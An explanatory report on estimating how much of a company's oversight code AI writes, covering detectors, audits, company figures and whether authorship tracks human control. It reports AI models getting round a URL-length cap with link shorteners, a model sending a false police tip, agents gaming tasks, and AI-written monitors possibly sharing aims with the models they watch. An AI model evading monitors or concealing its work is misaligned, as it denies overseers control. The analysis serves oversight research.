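When there is no record of who wrote a commit, the remaining evidence is its code and message. Content-based detection means guessing authorship from these. A detector scores each commit and flags those above some threshold as AI-written.

Suppose agents wrote 10 of 100 commits, and a detector flags 8 commits, 6 of which are agent-written. Its precision is the fraction of flagged commits that are agent-written, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its recall is the fraction of agent-written commits that it flags, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its false-positive rate is the fraction of human-written commits that it flags, 2 out of 90, or about 2%. A lower threshold would catch more agent-written commits but would usually flag more human-written ones.

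ROC AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups across all possible thresholds. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-written commit has a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

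AUC does not depend on how common AI-written commits are. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with a good AUC can still be wrong about most of the commits it flags.

### What the largest test found

Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 open-source repositories. They used the agents' accounts and commit trailers to label commits by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules. They counted a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of AI and didn't come from a known bot. They then removed the signatures from the text, trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others. The main test covered 2,704,768 commits made between June 2025 and August 2026, of which the labelled agents had written 5.9%.

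The best detector on this test used TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one commit and rare in others. It had an AUC of 0.859, a precision of 0.332 and a recall of 0.497. It flagged about 240,000 commits, of which about 80,000 were the agents' and 160,000 were labeled as human. It missed about 80,000 other commits by the agents.

The table compares it with XGBoost, a method that combined 32 measurements of each commit, such as message length and the number of lines changed.

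| ROC AUC | TF-IDF | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| All agents, full input | 0.859 | 0.792 |
| All agents, without the commit message | 0.716 | 0.645 |
| Claude Code, all commits | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Claude Code, among commits of similar size | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Claude Code, when absent from training | 0.524 | 0.702 |

The two lowest figures, 0.543 and 0.524, come from different detectors. The word-based detector largely fails on an unfamiliar agent, but XGBoost still partly works because it relies less on vocabulary.

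Message length provides most of the signal. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. TF-IDF did just as well on the message alone as on the message and code together. A simple detector that used only the numbers of message words, changed lines and changed files had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as XGBoost with all 32 measurements. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, both detectors lost most of their ability to detect Claude Code.

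This makes pasted code harder to detect. The agents in the test wrote their own commit messages, but Lind writes hers when she commits the chatbot's function. The detector would have to rely on the code, and among commits of similar size, TF-IDF on code alone had an AUC of only 0.533 for Claude Code. No detector can identify who wrote a settings change such as `block_threshold: 0.90` from the line itself, because the line is the same whoever wrote it.

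A modern language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, did about as well as XGBoost on a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, with an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples. A method based on CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model, had the highest AUC on that sample, 0.852, using only the commit message. Its precision would be 0.169 at the 5.9% share, because it flags many more human commits than TF-IDF does. A better model may find a signal in the code that these missed, if there is one.

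Detectors also become outdated. A model trained on data from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot that July, 0.61 the following May and 0.78 in August 2026, without retraining. The dip coincided with fewer commit messages containing "Initial plan", a phrase typical of Copilot's pull requests. A company that estimated Copilot's activity from such scores could have mistaken a change in template for a decline in activity.

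Detection is also harder for an unfamiliar agent, because someone has to choose the threshold before seeing the agent's work. When the researchers left Claude Code out of training and set XGBoost's threshold on the other agents, XGBoost flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. An AI company could face this problem whenever its engineers start using an unreleased model.

The human labels are uncertain too. Some of the 160,000 apparent false alarms may be unmarked AI code, in which case the detector's true precision is higher than 0.332. But Horikawa and colleagues warn that finding labelled commits after removing their labels differs from finding undisclosed use. Someone who hides an agent's work may also shorten its messages, and the test includes no known examples of this.

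### Why AgenTag's results look better

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reported a much higher score, an F1 of 97.2%, on the related task of identifying which of five agents had made a pull request. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. All 33,580 pull requests in the test came from agents, so the detector was not tested on human work.

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) extended the method and added the 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in the AIDev dataset. It uses each pull request's title, description, commit messages and code, along with measurements such as the number of files changed. Its F1 score for naming the agent was 0.957 when agents were weighted by their number of pull requests and 0.840 when all agents counted equally.

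AgenTag's performance varies widely between agents, which the averages don't show. Codex made 65% of the agents' pull requests and is easy to recognise because its titles, descriptions and messages are all short. Claude Code made only 1.4%. When AgenTag used only text with all explicit markers removed, its F1 was 0.983 for Codex but 0.446 for Claude Code. Restoring the markers raised the Claude Code score to 0.717, but this result is circular because the dataset's labels for those pull requests were based on Claude's trailer.

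The later paper also corrected the earlier one's claim that multi-line commit messages were Codex's most distinctive feature. The earlier paper had measured how much this feature helped to identify Codex, but not in which direction, and Codex's messages stood out for being brief. Removing the markers also showed that trailers had made Devin's messages look longer than they were. Without the markers, the share with several lines fell from 84% to 28%. Claude Code was the agent that actually wrote long, structured messages.

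Horikawa and colleagues attempted something closer to separating AI work from human work. On a sample with equal numbers of each, their tool, AgenTag, had an F1 of 0.89 with all its inputs and 0.85 with only the title and description. A stricter test used repositories that contained both human and AI pull requests, and kept the training and test repositories separate. There, the F1 was 0.81 with only the title and description and 0.65 with only the code. Both research groups found that agents are easier to recognise by how they describe a change than by the code.

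Several differences between the tests explain most of the gap. A pull request usually contains more text than a commit, including a description that agents tend to write in a recognisable format. The commit study also leaves out Codex, the easiest agent for AgenTag to identify, because Codex commits have no reliable signature. Claude Code, the hardest to identify, made 83% of the agent commits in that study.

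Balancing the sample also affects the score. On their own balanced sample of commits, Horikawa and colleagues report a weighted F1 of up to 0.780, close to the 0.769 they cite for AgenTag when it reads only the commit messages of balanced pull requests. On their full test set, the weighted F1 was 0.919 even though two of every three flags were wrong, because human commits dominate the average.

AgenTag would have the same problem if AI work were rare. Assuming its 0.89 means it classifies 89% of each group correctly, about 34% of its flags would be right if agents had made only 5.9% of the pull requests. That is almost exactly the precision Horikawa and colleagues found.

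Ghaleb also used AgenTag to look for unmarked AI work among the pull requests labelled human. It gave 87 of them a probability above 0.9 of being AI-written. Of those 87, 39.1% contained an explicit AI marker that had been withheld from AgenTag, compared with 5.0% of all pull requests labelled human, so a high score is evidence of AI use. But 10 of the 40 highest-scoring cases remained inconclusive after Ghaleb read them. Instructing an agent to write in a plain, human style might also be enough to lower its score.

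### When most of the code is AI-written

Humans wrote most of the commits in the main test. At an AI company, AI may write most of them, as Anthropic's estimate of 80% for Claude suggests. That would change how likely a flagged commit is to be AI-written.

The calculation uses the detector's recall and false-positive rate. TF-IDF had a recall of 0.497. Its precision of 0.332 at a 5.9% share implies that it flagged about 6.3% of human commits. The table applies those rates to 1,000 commits at each share.

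| Out of 1,000 commits | 5.9% AI-written | 80% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written and flagged | 29 | 398 |
| Human and flagged | 59 | 13 |
| AI-written and not flagged | 30 | 402 |
| Human and not flagged | 882 | 187 |
| Flags that are right | 33% | 97% |
| Unflagged commits that are human | 97% | 32% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When AI writes 80% of commits, its flags are nearly always right, but flagging every commit would be right 80% of the time. About two thirds of the unflagged commits are also AI-written, so the hard task becomes confirming that a person wrote a commit.

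A company might need to do this if it relies on human-written monitors to guard against models sharing the same blind spots. For 95% of unflagged commits to be human-written at this share, the detector would have to catch almost 99% of AI-written commits while flagging only 6.3% of human-written ones. No detector in either study comes close. If AgenTag's errors followed the same assumption, 67% of the pull requests it left unflagged would be human-written.

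These figures assume the two rates would stay the same inside a company, which is unlikely. Staff who work with agents all day may start to write like them, and human commit messages in the open-source repositories have grown longer since 2020. The effect of an agent's share of commits on precision does appear in real data. With a detector fixed in June 2025, precision for Claude Code rose from 0.028 to 0.320 as its share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, although recall never exceeded 0.091. Correcting an estimated share for the detector's errors requires a separate calculation.

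### Disclosure, paste logs and controlled workspaces

The easiest remedy is to ask contributors whether they used AI. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that maintainers who need to know about agents' work require disclosure, for example through a trailer that is checked automatically before a merge. For oversight code, an answer should be required in every case, including "no AI used" and "don't know", so that a missing label isn't mistaken for evidence of human work. The question should also mention chatbots and autocomplete by name, since Lind may not think of a pasted function as an agent's work.

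Automated checks can confirm that a developer answered the disclosure question, but not that her answer was true. Disclosure therefore works best with developers who are honest but might forget to report pasted AI output. It has to happen at the time of the commit, before a developer loses track of which lines she wrote.

A code editor could record pastes, so that attribution does not rely on the programmer's memory. *PasteTrace* (2025) describes an editor built to detect plagiarism in programming courses. It uses invisible characters to hide identifiers for the computer and the project in any text a student copies. When someone pastes text without these identifiers, the editor logs it as coming from outside. It also records the time, place and content of every edit.

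In Lind's case, the log would show that 30 lines arrived at once from outside the editor, but not that a chatbot wrote them. The lines could have come from a manual or a colleague's email. PasteTrace's developers also found that email programs strip out the invisible characters. Lind could also use another editor, or retype the function from her phone.

Large companies can build tools that act on pasted code. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes Smart Paste, a feature of Google's internal editor that tens of thousands of developers use daily. Smart Paste uses a language model to adapt pasted code to its new surroundings, and its output accounts for more than 1% of all code produced. Such a feature also complicates attribution, since a function that Lind wrote herself may contain AI-written text after she pastes it into another file. A paste log would have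 to store the text before and after the model changed it.

The strictest option is to accept changes to oversight code only from workspaces that the company controls. Lind would edit the log pipeline on a remote machine that records typing, pastes and agents' edits, and the hosting service would reject changes uploaded from anywhere else. The only chatbot available there would be one whose answers the company stores. RECAP shows how to connect the two records. It saves the exact text that the AI proposed, takes frequent snapshots of the code, and looks for approximate matches between them within a limited time. Approximate matching could still recognise the chatbot's function after Lind renamed its variables.

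Even this wouldn't prove that a person wrote a change. Lind could still read a chatbot's answer on her phone and type it in, and under the convention for copied lines the text would still count as AI-written. The workspace would make this slow for a long function, but typing in a threshold would take her a few seconds. The log can establish at most that she typed the text and that no recorded tool supplied it.

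This arrangement places a considerable burden on engineers, who lose their own tools, work under close observation, and may have to wait for the workspace before making an urgent repair to a broken monitor. These restrictions would be hard to justify across an entire company. They are more reasonable for the small set of files that contain monitors, safety filters, thresholds and monitoring prompts, with an emergency route for urgent repairs. The authorship of changes made through that route should be recorded as unknown until someone checks it.

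Detectors can help reviewers choose which declarations of human authorship to check. In the main test, 31.6% of the commits in XGBoost's top-scoring 1% were AI-written, more than five times the overall share. A reviewer who starts with such commits will find undisclosed AI use faster than one who picks at random, if the undisclosed work resembles the labelled work. The reviewer should then look at the session records and talk to the developer, because a high score may only mean that the developer writes long commit messages.

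## Calculating the AI-written share of oversight code

Labels, account records and tool telemetry establish who wrote some of the changes to oversight code, and a detector can help identify which of the rest to examine. Calculating a single share from this incomplete evidence requires deciding which files are in scope, what counts as one change, and how to treat changes of unknown authorship. Each decision can change the result by ten percentage points or more.

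### Which files count

The simplest way to fix the scope is to keep a list of paths in the repository. For Lind's company, it might look like this:

```
monitor/**                    the monitor and its settings
log_pipeline/**
filters/**
prompts/monitor/*.txt         instructions for AI monitors
tools/fetch/limits.py         cap on address length
lib/risk_score/**             shared library the monitor uses
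service: safety-thresholds    settings stored outside git
```

The last two entries are the easiest to forget. The monitor gets its risk scores from a shared library, so an edit to that library can change which actions the monitor blocks even if nobody touches the `monitor` folder. Thresholds in a configuration service never appear in git, so the count has to include changes recorded in the service's own log.

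A monitor depends on shared libraries, and ultimately on its programming language and operating system, so the count of oversight code needs a boundary. A workable rule is to include any code the company maintains itself if changing it could alter what a monitor receives, records or blocks. This includes a function that reads tool calls before they reach the monitor, but not one that formats dates on a dashboard. Software can list everything a monitor imports, but a person has to decide which code meets the rule.

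Checking the list of oversight files against past failures helps show whether it is complete. At Anthropic, the list should include the code for the internal-testing switch that turned off a biological-weapons classifier for eleven months, and for the cap on URL length that Claude models got around with link shorteners. If the list leaves out files like these, it is probably missing others.

Suppose the full list covers 200 merged changes in one quarter. The company has records showing that AI wrote 110 of them, has verified that people wrote 30, and doesn't know who wrote the other 60. The table shows how removing one item from the list changes the recorded share.

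| Scope | All changes | Recorded as AI-written | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Without the shared library (50 changes, 45 recorded as AI-written) | 150 | 65 | 43% |
| Without a threshold file (25 changes, all by people) | 175 | 110 | 63% |

The code and its writers are the same in every row, so a company could lower its reported share by dropping the library that its agents edit most from the list. An engineer could do the same by accident by moving that library to a general-purpose folder. The company should set the list before the quarter begins and require a person to approve any edit to it. When the list changes, publishing one quarter's share under both versions would let readers separate the effect of the new scope from a real change in who writes the code.

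### Commits, pull requests or lines

Suppose Lind's team merges ten pull requests in a month. An agent wrote four, which add features and tests, and people wrote the other six, which adjust rules and thresholds.

| Unit | Agent | People | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Commits | 20 | 12 | 63% |
| Lines added | 1,200 | 120 | 91% |
| Lines surviving after 30 days | 700 | 110 | 86% |

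All four shares are correct. The number of commits depends partly on how often a tool saves its work. According to Amplifying, Google's agent Jules makes about 3.4 commits per pull request and GitHub's Copilot agent about 2, while Replit's agent makes one after every prompt. If Lind's team switched to squash merges, each pull request would become one commit and the agent's share of commits would fall from 63% to 40%.

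Counting lines has a different problem, because a few enormous commits can distort the share. In the totals that Horikawa and colleagues published for their open-source repositories, the five agents made 6.0% of the commits between June 2025 and August 2026 but only 5.5% of the changed lines, even though the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit 21. The mean human commit changed about 720 lines, more than thirty times the median, so a small number of commits must account for most of the total. Many of those are probably generated files or libraries copied in whole, and one such commit to a log pipeline could change more lines than a year of careful edits.

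For oversight code, the best main unit is the merged change, meaning one pull request or one saved edit in a configuration service. Reviewers approve whole changes, and counting them gives a new threshold the same weight as a 300-line feature. If a pull request also touches files outside the list, only its lines in listed files should decide whether it is AI-written. The share of lines added is worth reporting as a second figure, because a gap like the one between 40% and 91% shows that the agent writes the long changes and people write the short ones.

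None of these units reflects how much a change matters. Reporting separate shares for settings and prompts, program code, and tests would help. In the example, the agent's share of threshold changes could be zero even though it wrote nearly all the lines.

### Bounds when some authors are unknown

Call the total number of changes N. Of these, A are recorded as AI-written, H are verified as human-written and U are unknown. If people wrote every unknown change, the AI-written share is A/N. If AI wrote all of them, it is (A + U)/N. The true share must lie between the two:

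A/N ≤ AI-written share ≤ (A + U)/N

With N = 200, A = 110, H = 30 and U = 60, the lower bound is 110/200, or 55%, and the upper bound is 170/200, or 85%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range is certain to contain the true share, as long as the counts of 110 and 30 are right.

Any single number depends on an assumption about the unknown changes. A simple search for labels counts them all as human, which gives 55%. Leaving them out gives 110/140, or 79%, but this assumes that agents wrote the same proportion of the unknown changes as of the known ones. There is no reason to expect that, since changes often lack a record because of how someone made them, for example by pasting from a chatbot.

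The bounds also depend on how strictly the company sorts its changes. A change should count towards A only if a session log or line record shows that AI wrote most of the merged text. A `Co-authored-by` trailer can't show that. Suppose 40 of the 110 changes in A have only a trailer. Moving them to the unknown group leaves A = 70 and U = 100, and the range widens to between 35% and 85%.

H needs positive evidence as well, such as a log from a controlled workspace that shows Lind typing the change.

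### Auditing a random sample

The company can narrow the range by investigating some of the unknown changes. Suppose an auditor picks 20 of the 60 at random and finds that AI wrote 12 and people wrote 8. If the same proportion holds for all 60, AI wrote about 36 of them, and the estimated share is (110 + 36)/200, or 73%.

A sample of 20 could be unrepresentative by chance. The exact binomial method, a standard way of calculating a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 36% to 81% for the unknown changes, or between about 22 and 49 of the 60. Adding the 110 recorded changes gives an interval of roughly 66% to 79% for the overall share. This is slightly too wide, because the method assumes that the 20 came from an unlimited supply, when the auditor has examined a third of the group. Correcting for this narrows the interval to about 67% to 78%.

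Twenty investigations therefore reduce the uncertainty from 30 points to about 13. A sample this small is enough because the records already settle 140 changes, so sampling error affects only the other 60. If the auditor examined 40 of those 60 and again found 60% AI-written, the interval would narrow to about 70–76%.

The sample has to be random, and the auditor should draw it after the quarter ends so that nobody knows in advance which changes will be in it. The auditor can't use the changes that a detector scores highest instead. If the auditor found that 17 of the 20 highest-scoring unknown changes were AI-written, applying that 85% to all 60 unknown changes would put the overall share just above 80%, which is probably too high.

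Some investigations will fail. Suppose the 20 consist of 12 AI-written changes, 5 human ones and 3 that the auditor can't resolve. It is safer to calculate the share twice, counting the 3 first as human and then as AI-written, because dropping them would bring back the assumption that unknown changes resemble known ones. The estimate then ranges from 73% to 78%, or from about 66% to about 82% after also allowing for chance.

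The auditor should also check some of the changes the company has already classified. Suppose the auditor checks a random 22 of the 110 changes recorded as AI-written and finds that people mostly wrote 2 of them. At that rate, people mostly wrote 10 of the 110, which lowers the overall estimate from 73% to 68%. Errors in the records can easily affect the estimate as much as the unknown changes do, and auditing only the unknown changes would not reveal them.

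Small samples also limit what a company can say about trends. With samples of this size, a rise in the estimate from 73% in one quarter to 77% in the next could easily be due to chance. Public counts are even less stable. Amplifying warns that its estimates for agents that label their own work can swing by 30 to 40% between measurements because they rely on searches across all of GitHub. A company that counts commits in its own repositories doesn't have this problem.

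### What an auditor can look at

The best evidence is a record made at the time of the change. If it is unknown whether an AI wrote a change, an auditor can look for a session log on the developer's machine, requests to an AI provider from that day, and the original commits on the pull request's page, since a squash merge may have removed their labels. Branch names can also help. Codex, for example, often works on branches that begin with `codex/`.

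A record of edits in the code editor would be better still. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains its internal code-completion model on its engineers' editing history, which captures individual keystrokes. An auditor with such a history could see whether a function appeared one character at a time or all at once. Like a paste log, the history would not show who wrote the text, so the auditor would need to compare the timing with other records.

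Configuration files provide weaker evidence. Robbes and colleagues point out that some list which actions an agent may take without asking. If that week's settings let an agent write files in the monitor's folder without asking, the agent could have made the change, but the settings don't show that it did.

The auditor can also ask the developer, preferably within a few weeks, while they still remember the work. The answer is least reliable when the developer has something to hide.

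The company should write down what counts as sufficient evidence of authorship before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise an auditor who expects a low share may accept a developer's word for some changes and demand a log for others. Having two people judge each change separately, and recording its authorship as unknown if they disagree, would make it harder to apply the standard selectively. An AI system can search the logs for them, but a person should decide, particularly when the same model may have written the change.

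### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Some changes have no logs to audit, for instance because the company hadn't started keeping them yet. A detector can still give a rough estimate of the AI-written share if someone corrects for its errors.

The correction needs two error rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the fraction of human-written changes that the detector correctly leaves alone, or one minus the false-positive rate. The flagged changes are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

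flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The best detector in the full test by Horikawa and colleagues had a sensitivity of 0.497, and its precision implies a specificity of about 0.937. If it flagged 30% of a company's changes, the true AI-written share would be 0.237/0.434, or about 55%. As a check, if AI wrote 546 of 1,000 changes, the detector would flag 271 of the AI-written changes and 29 of the 454 human-written ones, for a total of 300, or 30%.

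The result is only as accurate as the two error rates, which come from labelled commits in open-source projects. The table shows how it changes if the rates inside the company are slightly different and the detector still flags 30%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.497 | 0.937 | 55% |
| 0.400 | 0.937 | 70% |
| 0.600 | 0.937 | 44% |
| 0.497 | 0.900 | 50% |

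Dividing by 0.434 also more than doubles any error in the flagged share. If the detector flags 60 of 200 changes, the underlying rate could be between about 24% and 36% through chance alone. The correction widens that range to about 40% to 69%, nearly as wide as the 55% to 85% range the company had before it audited anything. The company therefore learns less from running a detector on all 200 changes than from having a person investigate 20 of the unknown ones.

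The formula can even produce impossible answers. With these error rates, a detector would flag 6.3% of changes if people wrote everything and 49.7% if AI did. A flagged share of 4% would imply a true share of minus 5%, so at least one of the rates is wrong or the sample is too small. A company with enough audited changes could avoid some of these problems by measuring the detector's error rates on those changes.

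### When the agent is new to the detector

The correction fails worst when a company starts using an agent that the detector was not trained on. In the test that left Claude Code out of training, the word-based detector caught only 2.4% of Claude Code's commits. Its precision of 0.086 implies that it also flagged about 1.6% of human commits.

With those rates, the detector would flag 1.6% of changes if people wrote everything and 2.4% if Claude Code did. Across 200 changes, the difference would be fewer than two flags, so no correction could recover the AI-written share. If the company didn't know about the problem and used the old rates, it would calculate a negative share, which would at least show that something was wrong.

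A mixture of old and new agents is more dangerous because the estimate can be wrong and still look plausible. Suppose AI writes 55% of the changes, half of them with an old agent and half with a new one, and the specificity stays at 0.937. The detector catches 49.7% of the old agent's changes and 2.4% of the new agent's, so its overall sensitivity is about 26%. It flags 17% of all changes. From this, the formula with the old rates gives an AI-written share of 25%, less than half the real share.

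At an AI company, a detector-based share could therefore appear to fall just as an unreleased model takes over more of the work.

### What Google's figures count

Google has published a company-wide share of AI-written code several times since 2024, and its description of what it is counting has varied.

In October 2024, Pichai (2024), Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at the company and that engineers reviewed and accepted it. Six months later, in Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), he described the same 25% as code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" and said the number had risen to well over 30%. The second description is looser, since a change can involve one accepted suggestion and still be mostly human work. In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026) put the share of new code that is "AI-generated and approved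 by engineers" at 75% by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn.

None of these statements gives a unit, and this has already caused confusion. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported the 30% as the share of employees who accept AI-suggested code, which is a different quantity.

Tabachnyk and colleagues at Google define a measure used internally, the "fraction of code written by ML" (machine learning). They divide the number of characters that engineers accept from AI suggestions by the total number of accepted, typed and pasted characters, excluding very long pastes. The result was 28.7% for four weeks in March 2025. When they left all pasted text out of the total, it was 70.6% for the same four weeks.

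Together, the two figures imply that AI suggestions supplied 28.7% of the characters, engineers typed about 12%, and the remaining 59% or so were pasted. Google's AI therefore wrote a little over a quarter of the code if pastes count toward the total, or more than two thirds if they are excluded. Google Research's earlier account, *AI in software engineering at Google*, excluded them.

Neither version matches the AI-written share as defined for oversight code. Pasted text may include chatbot output, which the measure never counts as AI-written. Accepted suggestions also still count if the engineer deletes them before committing, which is the same problem that made "accepted lines" uninformative for agents.

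It is unclear which measure, if either, Pichai used. His April figure of "well over 30%" is much closer to the 28.7% for March 2025 than to 70.6%, so it was probably calculated by treating pastes in a similar way to the lower measure. Google has since moved towards agents that complete whole tasks, and may have replaced a measure designed for autocomplete. Some of the rise from 25% to 75% could therefore reflect a new definition, although it would be surprising if most of it did.

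### What Anthropic's figure counts

Anthropic's figure has a clearer definition. It is the share of lines merged to the company's production code that Anthropic could attribute to Claude, which was more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic adds that its attribution system has gaps and that the remaining lines weren't all written by hand, since some were automatically generated.

In the bounds above, the 80% is A/N, measured in lines. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the remaining lines it has verified as human-written, so the upper bound is close to 100%. Claude's share also depends on whether generated code is counted. If generated code made up 10% of all merged lines and Claude wrote 80%, excluding the generated code would raise Claude's share to 89%.

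Another of Anthropic's figures suggests that people wrote much less than the remaining 20%. The company says its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If exactly 80% of those lines were Claude's, the other 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's total daily output in 2024. Engineers with coding agents are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they did before. The comparison is loose, because the real share is above 80% and a typical engineer may differ from the average. But it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its attribution misses some of Claude's work.

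Anthropic's executives have also given a higher number. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* quotes the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, as saying that Claude writes "90%-plus" of the company's code. Both figures can be right because, according to Anthropic, such estimates include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only code merged to production.

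This makes Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% unsuitable for ranking the two companies. Anthropic counts merged lines, and Google doesn't say what it counts. Other companies' figures are even harder to compare. Thubron reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the share at 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. That figure covers all the existing code, some of it decades old, rather than just what the company adds each month. If AI wrote 75% of the new code and none of the old, and new code made up a tenth of the repository, AI would have written only 7.5% of the total.

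### From a whole company to its oversight code

The statements from Google and Anthropic cover each company's code as a whole, and the share for oversight code can't be calculated from the total. Suppose oversight code makes up 1% of the lines a company merges and AI writes 80% of all lines. The 20% written by people could include all of the oversight code or none of it. If AI went from writing none of the oversight code to writing all of it, the company-wide figure would rise by only one percentage point.

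The AI-written share of oversight code could differ in either direction. Engineers may take more care with a monitor than with an internal dashboard and write more of it themselves. But Anthropic built or extended large parts of its monitoring in the summer of 2026, when Claude was already writing most of the company's code, so the share for those parts could well be above 80%.

A company could settle the question without publishing any code. It would need to release the number of changes in each group, the unit, a general description of the scope list and the results of its audit. If Lind's company did this, an outsider could calculate the 73% and its interval, and see how much the estimate depends on the audit.

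## Whether the share shows how much control people keep

The share of changes to oversight code written by AI does not measure what happens to those changes afterward. There is a serious argument that a high share means people have lost most of their control over a company's AI systems, but it depends on that missing information. Many readers would draw that conclusion if Lind's company published its estimate that AI wrote 73% of the quarter's changes.

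### The argument from authorship to control

People control an AI system to the extent that they can find out what it is doing and stop or correct it. The argument has three premises:

1. Control depends partly on oversight code doing what people intend.
2. People understand code less well, and correct it less reliably, if they didn't write it.
3. An AI-written monitor may share the faults or aims of the systems it watches.

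If all three are true, a rising AI-written share would seem to be evidence that control is weakening.

Control depends partly on oversight code. People have some controls that need no monitor, such as cutting off an agent's login or network access, but they have to know when to use them. When a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic took more than two months to find out. Still, a monitor can work exactly as its owners intend and give them little control, for instance if they set it to check only 5% of the traffic.

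### Code that nobody on the team wrote

People who write code have to decide what each line should do, and in doing so they learn where it could fail. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Something like this may already be happening to the team that develops Claude Code. Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) that Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code. According to @IT's summary of their account, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, nobody on the team has a complete picture of the codebase, and the team thinks nobody needs one. When they want to understand part of it, they ask Claude to explain it.

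But programmers have always worked on code they didn't write. When the engineer who built a log pipeline leaves, her successors have to read and test it, just as they would if an agent had written it. Chan and colleagues also draw an analogy with high-level programming languages. These let developers build more complex software than they could by writing low-level instructions, and the software still behaves roughly as they intended.

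The compiler analogy is limited because a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, follows fixed rules and rarely makes mistakes. A request for fewer false alarms leaves much more for the agent to decide, since it could improve the risk scores or simply block less. Asking Claude to explain the result won't help if Claude has misunderstood the code.

So the premise is true of code that people have neither written nor studied. If Lind closely reads and tests a 30-line filter that an agent wrote, she may understand it better than one she wrote five years ago. Her ability to correct a filter depends on how well she knows it now, which the share doesn't measure because it is based on who wrote each filter.

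### Faults and aims that a monitor may share

A developer's tests of several models on real changes from a production codebase provide some evidence that models repeat their own mistakes. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no tested model from any company passed, so switching models doesn't always help.

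He also found 51 cases in his logs where another company's model reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of them, the other model found a serious bug. He warns that these numbers are rough because 12 of the 29 came from one large pull request and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. He also didn't compare these results with a second review by Claude, which might have caught some of the same bugs.

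A model can catch some of its own mistakes. techtrenches.dev's *AI Coding Pipeline* describes a security flaw that a model had just introduced and another instance of the same model caught in review. The flaw would have let any user write to any chat. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou accepts that his review agents have the same blind spots because they share a base model. But he says the writer has to get everything right at once, while a reviewer only has to find one thing worth a second look.

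Repeated reviews by the same model help less if they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the model misses 30% of faults in each review. If the misses are independent, the chance that five reviews all miss a given fault is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But suppose the model never notices a fifth of all faults and misses one in eight of the others at random. It still misses 30% in each review, but all five reviews miss about 20% of faults, and adding more reviews by the same model would hardly change that.

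Shared aims would be worse than shared blind spots, because a model with a goal its developers didn't intend might write a monitor that leaves other models free to pursue it. There is much less evidence about shared aims. Chan and colleagues propose counting incidents in which AI systems try to subvert real research work, and judging whether each one looks deliberate or could have come from a misunderstood instruction. They warn that the count could be far too low, since such systems might also try to avoid detection.

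The premise is plausible, but the share is a poor measure of the risk. The risk depends on which model wrote the monitor, which model it watches, and who or what checked the code. A monitor for a new Claude model adds the same amount to the share whether an older Claude, a competitor's model or the new model itself wrote it.

### Automation can improve oversight or weaken it

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight it gets. A company's capacity for oversight consists of its expertise, staff and tools, but the company may not use all of that capacity, either to save money or through negligence.

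Automation can move the gap in both directions:

| | How automation could narrow the gap | How it could widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Agents do routine work, which gives people more time for oversight | The company employs fewer people who could review the work |
| Tools and understanding | AI speeds up the development of monitoring tools | Results and errors become harder for people to understand |
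| Errors | Agents may make fewer mistakes than people | Agents may make more, or find ways to score well without doing the task |
| Volume and stakes | More automated checks can run at once | Agents produce more work to check, and each decision may matter more |

The number of code changes can grow much faster than any company can hire people to review them. According to Wang, Anthropic's main codebase took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. The company can have AI systems do most of the reading, but Chan and colleagues note that people may use the time they save to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

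A rising share alone is weak evidence that control is weakening, because better coding agents raise the share whether or not control is weakening. The evidence is stronger if the company has added no reviewers, monitoring tools or tests while the share rose.

### Two teams

Imagine two teams that each merge 200 changes to oversight code in a quarter. On the first team, agents write 190 of them, or 95%. A person who didn't request the change and a model from a different company both review each one. Every month, staff add known faults to a test copy of the monitor to see whether the reviewers find them.

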